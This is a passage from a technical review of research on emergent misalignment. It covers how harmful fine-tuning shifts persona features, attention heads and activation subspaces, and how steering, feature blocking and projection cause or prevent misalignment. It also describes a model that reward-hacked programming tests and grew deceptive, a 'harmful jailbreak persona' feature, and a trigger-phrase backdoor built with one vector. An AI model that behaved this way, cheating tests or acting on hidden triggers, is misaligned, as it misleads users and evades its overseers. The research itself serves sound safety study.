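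Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment by different amounts. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports that steering almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. One feature can therefore cause misalignment by itself without accounting for all of it in every fine-tune. The features also cause different behaviours. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature caused factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviours in any of the fine-tuned models.

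A further experiment supports Wang and colleagues' idea that strengthening a bad character reduces the training loss. They steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona, without training it, and measured its loss on the fine-tuning data. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice.

The feature can also become more active in models that score zero for misalignment on the standard test. Its activity increased substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad. It also rose in a GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, which had become more deceptive on other tests. These increases may be early warnings, but they don't establish that a model is broadly misaligned.

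Training on bad advice also lowers the activation of some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 that fell most. The one that fell furthest activates most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn and on explanatory text that resembles ChatGPT's usual tone. Steering with this "assistant persona" feature brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. However, many of the features that restored alignment did little to misalign the original model when steered downwards. This evidence suggests that training on bad advice strengthens features that drive the misalignment and weakens others that protect against it.

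### How much of the dictionary changes

In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the comparison on four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). They trained rank-32 adapters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same field. Changes caused by the field alone should then largely cancel out.

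Between 7% and 27% of features shifted, depending on the model and layer, or roughly 9,000 to 35,000 in a dictionary of 131,000. A small fraction of these accounted for most of the total shift. The percentage also depends on the amount of text, because each token activates only about 50 to 100 features and a feature that is inactive in both models has a shift of zero. If the 44 test prompts averaged 20 tokens, a model with 64 active features per token could activate at most 56,320 different features, or 43% of the dictionary. The actual number would be much lower because the same features activate on many tokens. More varied text would probably raise the 7–27% figure without any change to the fine-tune.

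Most of the 200 features that rose or fell furthest had no obvious connection to alignment. They responded to the structure of a conversation or to particular tokens. Among the rest, the same categories recurred in all four models:

| Rose after harmful training | Fell after harmful training |
|---|---|
| Requests to bypass a model's restrictions | Refusal |
| Sarcasm and mockery | Responses to a person in crisis |
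| Manipulation | Empathetic language |
| Role-play outside the assistant's role | The assistant's identity |

The pattern was clearest in the middle layers. Features of prompt structure dominated the early layers, and features of output structure the later ones.

Vetter and colleagues then used the features' descriptions to choose 126 candidates for steering. Of these, 25 caused misalignment in models trained on good advice. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% from harmful fine-tuning. How far a feature had shifted did not predict how much misalignment it caused. In three of the models, they also steered with 50 random features from the same 200 most-shifted ones, and these produced at most 0.2% misaligned answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. So a large shift is usually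 a by-product of fine-tuning rather than a cause of misalignment. A feature's ability to cause misalignment also did not predict its ability to remove it, since the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B failed to realign the misaligned models across all three fields.

If large shifts are a poor guide, a search that begins with them may miss important features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimate each feature's effect on a particular answer. For a feature with direction d, the estimate at one token is

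−(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d).

Here a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to a. The first factor measures how strongly extra activity along the direction would lower the loss, making the answer more likely, and the second measures how much more active the direction is than usual. A feature that is very active but has no influence on the answer scores zero. Like the first-order formula for weight changes, this is reliable only if the gradient stays roughly constant over the range involved.

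They took a model trained on inaccurate health information and compared these scores between misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts. The 100 features whose scores differed most included more that could steer misalignment than the 100 whose activations had changed most. The strongest was a "provocative" feature, which responds to heated political argument. It was also the strongest in another model, which sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. So a feature that carries misalignment in one fine-tuned model may not be specific to misalignment.

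### Blocking twenty features during training

Steering shows the effect of raising or lowering a feature in a finished model. To test whether the fine-tuned behaviour depends on a feature, researchers can prevent it from changing during training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (*BLOCK-EM*, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice and searched the 250 features that rose most and the 250 that fell most at layer 20. They selected 20 that could both misalign the base model and repair the misaligned one.

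They then trained again from the base model with an added penalty. If a selected feature rises under harmful training, its penalty at each token is

max(0, z_current − z_base)²,

where z is the feature's activity in the model under training or in a frozen copy of the base model. An increase from 1 to 3 costs 4, while a decrease costs nothing. For features that fall under harmful training, the signs are reversed. A strength λ multiplies the total before it joins the ordinary training loss.

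Without the penalty, 40% of answers to the held-out test prompts were misaligned. This fell to 21% with λ at 1,000 and to 2.8% at 100,000, though 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from other training data. With λ at 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93% over six domains, while the models still learned to give the bad advice in the training data almost as well as they did without the penalty. Penalising 20 random features had no effect, and penalising the 20 with the largest shifts reduced misalignment by a smaller amount.

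When training continued beyond one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even at high penalties. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after layer 20, so later layers learning to work around the constraint cannot fully explain it. When they took a model whose misalignment had returned and replaced its layer-20 activations with the base model's as it generated each token, the misalignment disappeared. This showed that the signal was still passing through layer 20. They repeated their search and found other features in that layer that could steer the behaviour, and blocking these as well kept misalignment lower.

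Training thus seems to produce misalignment through the original 20 features first, but that doesn't make them necessary. A model in which they look normal could still be misaligned through other features at the same layer.

### Attention heads shared by three fine-tunes

A feature describes what an activation contains but not which components put it there. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the attention heads involved in misalignment in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they had fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. They used rank-32 adapters on the attention and MLP projections. Such adapters normally cover seven matrices in each of the model's 36 layers, or 252 in all.

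To trace the misalignment, Haseeb and Tahir first computed a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model. They took 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer, and averaged the model's residual stream over each answer. The direction was the mean difference between the misaligned and aligned averages. At layer 23, the fine-tuned models' activations at the end of a prompt had clearly moved towards this direction compared with the base model's, so Haseeb and Tahir used that layer to measure each head's effect.

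They then patched the output of each of the 368 heads in the preceding layers, one at a time, from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Each head's score is the resulting increase in the cosine between the layer-23 activation and the misalignment direction.

Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five for all three fine-tunes. Copying all five top heads together into the base model closed about 22% of the gap in cosine for the medical model, 48% for finance and 52% for sports. One random set of heads from the same layers closed 3% to 5%.

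For the behavioural test, they reversed the procedure. While each fine-tuned model wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the base model's outputs for the same text. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the top five.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
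| Top five heads restored to base | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads restored to base (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Top five minus random, in points (95% interval) | −10.6 (−20.2 to −1.7) | −42.8 (−53.9 to −31.9) | −31.5 (−44.7 to −19.7) |

The selected heads outperformed all ten random sets in every model, and the number of coherent answers rose slightly. But the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The intervals come from resampling those prompts, so they account for variation among the nine but not for other kinds of prompt. For the medical model, the interval comes close to zero.

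Haseeb and Tahir also exchanged the outputs of the three shared heads between the fine-tuned models. Resetting a model's own heads to base reduced its preference for misaligned answers, measured on fixed pairs of answers. Using another model's heads instead restored on average 59% to 119% of the lost preference. The heads therefore seem to function similarly in the three models. Some of the similarity may reflect the setup, because all three models came from the same base model and all the answer pairs came from the medical model.

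Training changed weights throughout the network, yet resetting five of its 576 heads removed about 41% of the misalignment in the medical model and roughly three quarters in the other two. As with the heads that respond to misleading hints, this doesn't show where the important weight changes are, because the five heads could be where the effects of many small changes in earlier layers combine. The remaining misalignment may pass through other heads or through the MLPs, which the tracing did not test.

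### What "few" depends on

The researchers chose the cutoffs of ten, twenty and five, and none of the rankings is known to drop sharply after its cutoff. In *BLOCK-EM*, larger sets of up to 100 features generally reduced misalignment further but also tended to interfere with the intended task. Each pair of fine-tunes shared seven of their top ten heads, so a longer list would have included more shared heads. The random controls are better evidence of concentration than the counts, because equally small sets chosen at random had much less effect.

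The number of features also depends on the autoencoder's dictionary. Four of the ten persona features in GPT-4o concern kinds of sarcasm, and their directions are more similar to each other than the directions of random features are. A coarser dictionary might combine some of them. An autoencoder trained before fine-tuning has no feature for a direction that fine-tuning creates, so it would represent such a change as a mixture of old features or leave it out.

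The results also depend on the choice of layer. All the features that caused misalignment in the open models came from the middle layers, but Vetter and colleagues could not search every layer systematically. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that blocking had a much weaker effect at the final layer. The top heads in the Qwen models all lie in layers 17 to 22, just before the layer where the tracing measured their effect. Measuring at another layer might have favoured different heads.

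In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how far fine-tuning moved a model's average activation over 115 neutral prompts, a method that doesn't need a feature dictionary. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a single axis accounted for 37% to 78% of the variation between fine-tunes, and five axes accounted for at least 97%. This supports the idea that the changes are concentrated in a few directions, but the analysis covered only twelve fine-tunes per model, and averaging over prompts hides any shifts that differ from one prompt to another.

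They also projected the changes onto seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. One axis explained 78.6% of the variation in these projections, and it stayed nearly the same for adapters of rank 4 to 128. However, in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, training on harmless mathematics problems moved the activations in almost the same direction along these traits as training on bad medical advice did, though less far.

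## Blocking one subspace in the activations and in the weight updates

In an experiment from July 2026, removing one small subspace from the activations during fine-tuning prevented misalignment, but removing the same subspace from the weight updates made no difference. If misalignment passes through a few directions in the activations, one might have expected that stopping the weights from writing along those directions would also prevent it.

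### A subspace found before harmful training

The experiment used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers and a 5,120-dimensional residual stream. Most of the persona features and misalignment directions described so far came from comparing a misaligned model with its base or from the misaligned model's own answers. In this experiment the subspace came from the base model alone, so harmful fine-tuning can't have created it.

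The extraction starts with a question about medicine, finance, sport or code. The base model answers it once under a neutral instruction and then reads the same answer twice. In one reading, the system prompt describes the speaker as "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance". In the other, it describes a careful and helpful writer. The answer's tokens are identical in both readings, so any difference in their activations comes from the system prompt and not from the answer. (The two prompts can also differ in length, which may contribute a little.)

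Each domain had 12 such pairs. Subtracting the average activation over the answer in the careful reading from the average in the reckless reading gives one vector for each pair at each of 24 middle layers, or 12 × 24 = 288 vectors per domain. The four strongest singular vectors of this set span the domain's rank-4 persona subspace.

The persona subspaces of different domains overlap strongly. Overlap here is the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.513 over the six pairs of domains, while two random rank-4 subspaces would score 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. Strong overlap isn't unique to personas, since subspaces for writing style, such as formal versus casual, scored even higher, at 0.801. But the persona subspace is mostly distinct from style, because 82% of the part shared across domains lay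 outside the corresponding style subspace.

The interventions used subspaces of rank at most 4, built in the same way but separately at layers 18, 24 and 30. These subspaces were fixed before any misaligned model was trained.

### Removing the subspace from the activations during training

Let the columns of Q be the persona directions at one layer, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The intervention replaces the residual stream h with

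h − Q·Qᵀ·h

at every token during training. The evaluation then ran without this projection, so it measured what the weights had learned.

After ordinary fine-tuning on risky financial advice, 27.7% of answers were misaligned. Projecting out the persona subspace during training reduced the rate to 0.0% over 2,100 answers from three training runs. Projecting out random subspaces of the same rank at the same layers gave 27.5%. For extreme-sports advice, projecting out the persona subspace reduced misalignment from 25.9% to 0.0%.

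A second pass through the financial data barely changed the result. With the projection, 0.02% of answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% without it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had penalised changes in 20 features and found that misalignment returned with longer training. The projection may be harder to get around because it removes everything along the chosen directions, whereas their penalty only discouraged certain changes.

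The random control matched the persona subspace in number of directions but not in how much the model uses them. A random rank-4 subspace contains on average less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length, and the persona subspace contains much more. Removing four other heavily used directions might also interfere with training, but the experiment didn't test this.

A more serious limitation is that blocking the subspace also stopped the model from learning the reckless behaviour in its training data. The model gave reckless answers to 90.2% of test questions about finance without the projection, and to none with it. The judge scored these answers on the same alignment scale as the others, so any intervention that makes every answer aligned must reduce this figure to zero. The result therefore doesn't show that one can keep the narrow behaviour and remove only its spread to other subjects.

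Insecure code allows a better test, because one can measure the insecure coding separately from the alignment of the model's other answers. Drake and Eberstadt trained rank-32 adapters on insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct while projecting out a single misalignment direction in the late layers. This reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they projected out a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of coherent code answers, close to the 10.4% with the random projection. In two further training seeds, misalignment was also lower with the chosen direction projected out than with a random one. Blocking a direction can therefore reduce broad misalignment while keeping most of the insecure coding, although some misalignment remained here.

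### Adding the subspace to the untouched model

The July experiment also tested whether the persona directions could cause misalignment without fine-tuning. It added the strongest of the four directions at each of the three layers to the base model's activations while the model wrote its answers. The strength of the addition is the length of the added vector as a fraction of a typical activation's length.

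| Strength | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% |

Random vectors of the same length caused no misalignment at strengths up to 0.30. The fall at 0.50 doesn't mean the model recovered, because almost all its answers were incoherent and 87% of the coherent ones were misaligned. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3.5-27B with another steering vector. Misalignment rose from 0.32% at a strength of 1 to 37.38% at 2.5, then fell to 0% at 5, where the text had degenerated. (The two papers use different scales for strength.)

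The 45.4% exceeds the fine-tuned model's 27.7%, but both figures depend on how one averages the answers. The 45.4% is an average that weights each group of related prompts equally and excludes answers about the subject of the training data. Counting every answer equally, including those on that subject, gives 58.3%. The steering strength is also a free choice, so the comparison doesn't show that the subspace accounts for everything fine-tuning did.

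Drake and Eberstadt had much less success with a direction taken from misaligned models. When they transferred such a direction to models that shared only pretraining with its source, 2.83% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In the instruction-tuned model, the direction produced no misaligned answers out of 800, while a persona vector built from that same model raised the rate to 11.5%. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that a direction taken from a fine-tuned model includes changes specific to that fine-tune, which don't correspond to misalignment in the original model.

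### Removing the subspace from the weight gradient

The weight version of the test used adapters on the two kinds of matrix that write directly to the residual stream, namely each attention step's output matrix and each MLP's last matrix. A low-rank adapter's weight difference is B·A, up to a scaling factor, and the columns of B determine which output directions it can write. Let U contain the persona directions from all three layers, up to 12 in total. At each training step, the experiment replaced the gradient for B with

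(I − U·Uᵀ)·gradient,

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the gradient that would make the adapter write along the persona directions. A further run did the opposite and kept only that part. The last column below is the share of reckless answers on the subject of the training data.

| Training | Matrices trained | Misaligned answers | Narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | seven kinds | 27.7% | 90.2% |
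| Subspace removed from activations | seven kinds | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | seven kinds | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | two kinds | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Subspace removed from weight gradient | two kinds | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Only the subspace kept in weight gradient | two kinds | 11.5% | 50.7% |

Removing the persona directions from the gradient had no visible effect on misalignment. An adapter trained only on the persona part of the gradient produced less than half as much misalignment as one trained without that part. Writing directly along the persona directions can therefore cause some misalignment, but isn't needed for it.

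The two interventions trained different matrices, so their results aren't fully comparable. This probably doesn't explain the difference between 0.0% and 26.6%, because ordinary fine-tuning produced almost the same misalignment with either set of matrices. Still, the experiment didn't include a run that projected the subspace out of the activations while training only the two kinds of matrix. The whole comparison also used only one model, with 14 billion parameters.

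Filtering the gradient also doesn't guarantee that the update stays out of the blocked subspace, because common optimisers rescale each entry of the gradient separately. The first step of Adam, one such optimiser, keeps little more than the signs of the entries. Suppose the blocked direction is (1, 2) and the filtered gradient is (2, −1), which is at right angles to it. The signs are (1, −1), whose dot product with (1, 2) is −1, so the update still moves along the blocked direction. A similar filter in the same project, described below, kept the final weights almost entirely out of its blocked subspace, but the paper doesn't report this measurement for the persona subspace.

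### How later layers can restore a blocked direction

The chain rule suggests why the weight filter could fail even if it removed the persona direction from every weight update. Consider a residual stream with two coordinates, *a* and *p*, where *p* is the amount of the persona direction. Suppose a later layer of the base model already adds 3*a* to *p*. An update to an earlier layer that raises *a* by 1 then raises *p* by 3 at the later layer, even though the update writes nothing to *p*.

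More generally, let an update change the residual stream by δ at an early layer, and let J be the derivative of a later layer's activation with respect to the earlier one. For a small change, the persona coordinate along a direction u changes by about

uᵀ·J·δ.

The filter ensures that uᵀ·δ = 0, but uᵀ·J·δ can still be nonzero. Because of the skip connection, J is the identity plus the effects of the layers in between. The identity contributes uᵀ·δ, which is zero, but those layers can contribute a lot.

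The chain rule also shows why training would find this indirect route. If L is the training loss, the gradient with respect to *a* is

dL/da = ∂L/∂a + 3·∂L/∂p.

Suppose *a* has no direct effect on the loss, but each unit of *p* lowers it by 1. Then dL/da = −3, so training raises *a*, which raises *p*. Filtering what the update writes to *p* leaves this gradient unchanged. Setting *p* to zero in the activations after the later layer makes the loss independent of *p*, so dL/da becomes 0. This projection therefore removes both the persona and the gradient that would produce it indirectly.

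This explanation fits the results, but the July experiment didn't test it directly. A direct test would calculate how the persona coordinate depends on every weight, including through later layers, which takes one backward pass per prompt. It would then block weight changes that raise the coordinate by any route and check whether misalignment falls. The 0.0% rate with activation blocking also suggests that training did not teach the layers after 30 to restore the persona once the last projection had removed it, though they could in principle have done so.

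### Restricting where the weights may write

If fine-tuning can work without writing along the persona directions, its updates may tend to write along other directions. The July experiment was a search for these directions in three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Combining the main output directions of the models' adapters gave an eight-dimensional subspace, which the paper calls the write core.

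In a new fine-tune, the write core contained 17.1% of the squared norm of the adapters' B matrices. A random subspace of this size would contain 8/5,120, or 0.16%, about a hundredth as much. Filtering the gradient as before, but with the write core as the blocked subspace, reduced the write core's share to 0.08%.

Misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, based on 700 answers and one training run per model. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. A more sensitive measure was the margin, the log-probability of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. Blocking the write core lowered the average margin by 0.541, while blocking a random subspace lowered it by 0.149. The evidence for this effect was also borderline, with a one-sided p-value of 0.033 when treating every test item as independent and 0.052 when grouping items by prompt.

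The restriction had a much larger effect on the model's ability to write as a bad character when asked, for instance in a villain's dialogue. The margin for this ability fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while blocking a random subspace left it at 9.56. So misalignment can develop almost as strongly without the write core, even though fine-tunes concentrate their changes there, and blocking it damages a legitimate ability. The experiment didn't measure how much the write core overlaps with the persona subspace.

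### Removing the subspace after training

Projecting the persona subspace out of a model's activations is less effective once the model is misaligned. Doing this while a fine-tuned model generated answers reduced misalignment from 27.9% to 17.7%, a relative reduction of about 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%). Projecting out a random subspace instead gave 28.2% misalignment. The subspace therefore seems more important for learning misalignment than for expressing it, although projection at three layers may be too weak to stop a behaviour the model has already learned.

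Directions taken from the misaligned model itself can work much better. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* studied a Qwen model of the same size with nine rank-one adapters trained on bad medical advice. Removing a separate direction at each layer reduced misalignment from 11.25% to 0%, and using a single direction reduced it to 1%. However, that model had much smaller adapters, which may also partly explain the stronger result.

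Drake and Eberstadt tested removing directions from a 32B model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction in a band of layers reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a direction from insecure-code training had no such effect. Removing a persona vector built before the harmful training didn't help either, although adding it to the original model had caused misalignment. That last test was limited because they removed the vector only at the final layer, and removing it at every layer made the model incoherent. In Vetter and colleagues' earlier work, too, features that could cause misalignment could not always be used to remove it.

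The July experiment then tried three edits to the weights. Each projected persona directions out of matrices that write to the residual stream, and each had a different purpose:

- The first edit tried to separate being misaligned from being able to write a bad character. It took a direction that distinguishes a misaligned assistant from an aligned one, removed the part involved in quoting villains, and projected the rest out of six of the base model's matrices. The margin for misaligned answers fell by 0.23, but the margin for writing bad characters fell by 0.46, so the edit did not selectively reduce misalignment.
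- The second subtracted the persona component from the weight differences of three misaligned models. Fine-tuning had raised their misalignment margins by about 30, and the subtraction lowered them by at most 0.15.
- The third tried to protect the base model by removing the persona subspace from the same six matrices, two at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Adding the persona direction to the activations still raised the misalignment margin, at the same starting strength as before and slightly more steeply.

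The second edit removed little, because the persona component made up only about 0.3% of the weight change by squared norm. A random 12-dimensional subspace would contain about 0.23% (12/5,120), so the weight changes were barely concentrated along the persona directions. This agrees with the gradient result, where blocking those directions made no difference.

After the third edit, the original extraction was repeated on the edited model to check whether the persona had moved to other directions. It had not, since about 97% of the new direction, by squared length, lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. The edit removed only what six matrices could write along the persona directions, and the rest of the network could still write there. The activation at layer 18 also contains the contributions of all the earlier layers, which the edit didn't change.

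These failures don't rule out other weight edits. All three edits were based only on what a matrix writes directly, and none removed the write core from a model after training. The tests also measured only the probabilities of fixed answers, not how the edited models answered questions freely.

### When steering away makes misalignment worse

Steering away from a direction, unlike projecting it out, means subtracting a fixed amount of it at every token. Drake and Eberstadt steered this way during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and misalignment increased. Their results are averages over three training seeds.

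| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.2% | 19.2% |
| Steering away from the misalignment direction | 49.7% | 28.4% |

Steering with random vectors of the same length gave 15.5% to 19.4% in the smaller model and 12.0% on average in the larger one. The increase therefore depends on the vector's direction and isn't a general effect of disturbing the activations.

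They suggest that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose the model fits the training data best when its persona coordinate is 3, and the steering subtracts 4. The weights must then learn to produce 7, and when the steering stops, the coordinate is 7 instead of 3. A projection creates no such incentive, because it sets the coordinate to zero whatever the weights produce. By the same logic, adding the harmful direction during training can prevent the weights from learning it, and an existing method does this.

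Drake and Eberstadt also think the training data matters. They suggest that the misalignment direction is a shortcut for learning insecure code, so blocking it forces the model to learn the task another way. With openly harmful medical advice, they think the direction is part of the solution, so training counteracts steering against it. But their experiments can't separate the effect of the data from that of the intervention. During training, they used projection only with adapters and insecure code, and they subtracted the direction with full fine-tuning and medical advice. They applied projection to the medical model only after training.

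The July experiment is some evidence that the type of intervention matters. Its financial and sports advice was also openly harmful, but projecting out the persona subspace during training reduced misalignment to zero. Those runs used adapters in a 14B model, so full fine-tuning might respond differently. Projecting the direction out during full fine-tuning on the medical advice would help settle the question.

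## Adapters that act like one added vector

In the experiments so far, researchers chose a direction and then added it to the activations or removed it. Fine-tuning can also settle on a single direction by itself. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that adapters with room for 64 output directions used almost only one, and that a single added vector could take an adapter's place. (The Wang who led this work is not the one who led the study of persona features.)

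### Facts that the training data only imply

In out-of-context reasoning, a model answers new kinds of question using facts that are implicit in its fine-tuning data but never stated there. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) introduced two of the tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one, the training examples give distances between known cities and a place with a code name such as City 50337. No single example identifies the place, and the known cities are all at least 2,000 km from it. After training, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country or its food. In the other task, the training examples give inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, and the model then has to define the function in words or code.

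The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions and did worse than GPT-4 on the tasks both attempted. It also did worse when it saw up to 200 such examples in its prompt than when it trained on them. This suggests that the model works out the hidden fact during training, not when it answers.

A third task, from Betley and colleagues, has 288 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to post a meme that will certainly get 100 likes or one that will get either 1,000 or none. The model is trained to always take the gamble or always avoid it, and neither option is labelled as risky. When asked, the model then describes itself as risk-seeking or cautious. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) puts this task in the same class as the hidden cities because in both the model infers a pattern from many separate examples.

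Wang, Engels and colleagues used all three tasks with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They trained rank-64 adapters either on every layer's MLP or on the last matrix of a single MLP. For risky and safe choices, an adapter at layer 22 alone did as well as adapters in every layer. For the hidden cities and functions, the single-layer adapters did better, because adapters in every layer barely generalised to the new questions, probably as a result of overfitting the training set. The tests below therefore apply only to single-layer adapters.

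### Forty shifts along one line

Wang, Engels and colleagues measured what an adapter added to a matrix's output on the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. This gave 40 vectors of the form ΔW·x, or 780 pairs to compare. The cosine similarities were almost always close to 1 in absolute value. If the adapter had spread its shifts evenly over 64 directions, a typical value would have been about 0.125 (1/√64). *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, an earlier report by three of the same researchers, found the same with a rank-4 adapter on about 90 tokens of text about poetry, except at the first token.

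A rank-64 adapter can behave this way if one term dominates the sum

ΔW·x = σ₁·(q₁·x)·p₁ + … + σ₆₄·(q₆₄·x)·p₆₄.

Suppose the first term adds 10 units along p₁ at every token, and each of the other 63 adds 0.2 units with a sign that varies from token to token. The shifts at two tokens then have a cosine of about 100/(100 + 63 × 0.04), or 0.98. The first term could dominate because σ₁ is much larger than the other strengths, which would make the weight difference nearly rank-one. It could also dominate because the inputs all have a large component along q₁, in which case other text might produce larger shifts along the other directions. The cosines are consistent with both explanations, and two short passages are a narrow sample.

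An adapter can use more than one direction. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) interprets its adapters, which were trained to keep summaries factual, as several steering vectors, each with its own input direction that determines how strongly the vector is applied.

### Using one vector alone

The absolute cosines show that the 40 shifts lie along one line, but they ignore length and sign, so the adapter could still be adding different amounts at different tokens. To test whether a constant amount is enough, Wang, Engels and colleagues extracted a single vector from the shifts, either as their strongest common direction or as the average of the shifts scaled to length 1. They set its length to the average amount the adapter had added along it. On the hidden function 3x + 2, the extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but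 their results varied more and they generalised less well.

They then trained a vector directly, with all the model's weights frozen. It matched or beat the adapters on every task without a backdoor. But the vectors had some advantage because the experimenters chose where to add them, whereas an adapter has to learn where to act. They added the vector only at the tokens of the code name for the hidden cities and functions, and only at the last token before the answer for the risk task.

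Their explanation is that the base model already represents concepts such as caution, and that many later computations use the representation. Moving the activations towards it reduces the training loss and also changes the answers to other questions. In support of this, many of the vocabulary words closest to the extracted safety vector mean "cautious" or "reduce" in various languages, and the words furthest from it include "thrill". However, the vector for Tokyo had no recognisable words near it.

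The interim report also looked for a separate mechanism that the model uses to report its attitude to risk. Adding the safety vector affected the model's self-descriptions at roughly the same layers where it affected the model's choices. Rewording the questions to avoid the word "you" made little difference. Both results suggest that the model has no such mechanism.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the test to models trained on insecure code and on Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a secret word. They asked the models about their trained behaviour and counted the answers that described it correctly.

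| Correct self-descriptions | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-rank adapters, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-one adapter, best single layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector extracted from the rank-one adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

A rank-one adapter can only add multiples of a single vector at its own output, so the extracted vectors mainly test whether adding a constant multiple is enough. It nearly was, but it fell furthest short on insecure code.

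### Different vectors with the same effect

Training does not find the same vector every time, which is surprising if it works by finding a concept that the base model already represents. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained vectors for one hidden function with five random seeds, and the vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. They also had low cosine similarity with the activation for the function's real name minus the activation for its code name, although that vector works well in early layers too. In the interim report, a trained safety vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the one extracted from the adapter.

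One explanation is that many directions have no effect on later layers. Suppose everything after a certain layer depends only on the sum of two coordinates. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) then all have the same effect, even though the first two are at right angles. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) states the general case: if J is the derivative of the model's output with respect to the activation, and J·v₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. J depends on the prompt, so the two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if J·v₀ = 0 on every prompt.

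Their experiments are weaker evidence than the algebra. They added random vectors at right angles to a steering vector and found that the style of the output changed by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. But the original vector was still present at full strength, and a random direction seldom has much effect. They also compared vectors extracted by two methods, with cosines between them ranging from −0.54 to 0.32. The outputs differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations, which could mean either that both vectors worked or that neither had much effect.

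*Small Vectors, Big Effects* found limits to this freedom. It trained vectors for mathematical reasoning at two layers, then trained replacements that had to be at right angles to the originals. None performed as well.

A low cosine between two fine-tunes' vectors is therefore poor evidence that the fine-tunes taught different things. Bozoukov and colleagues found cosines of −0.27 to 0.19 between the vectors for risky choices and insecure code, but training on one task with different seeds might have produced similar cosines. Their transfer test is more convincing. Using one task's vector on the other task's questions gave correct self-descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time, so the models probably don't share one general direction for describing themselves.

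### A constant vector with a conditional effect

Wang, Engels and colleagues also trained a backdoor that makes the model take risks when a trigger phrase is present and play safe otherwise. A single vector achieved nearly 100% accuracy on unseen questions of the training type, even though they added it to the last token whether or not the trigger was present.

They propose that the added vector works through attention. An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key and a value from each token it can read. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head copies. A constant vector at the last token changes that token's queries in later layers. If the new queries match the trigger's keys, and the trigger's values happen to point towards risk, the head copies that direction to the last token only when the trigger is present.

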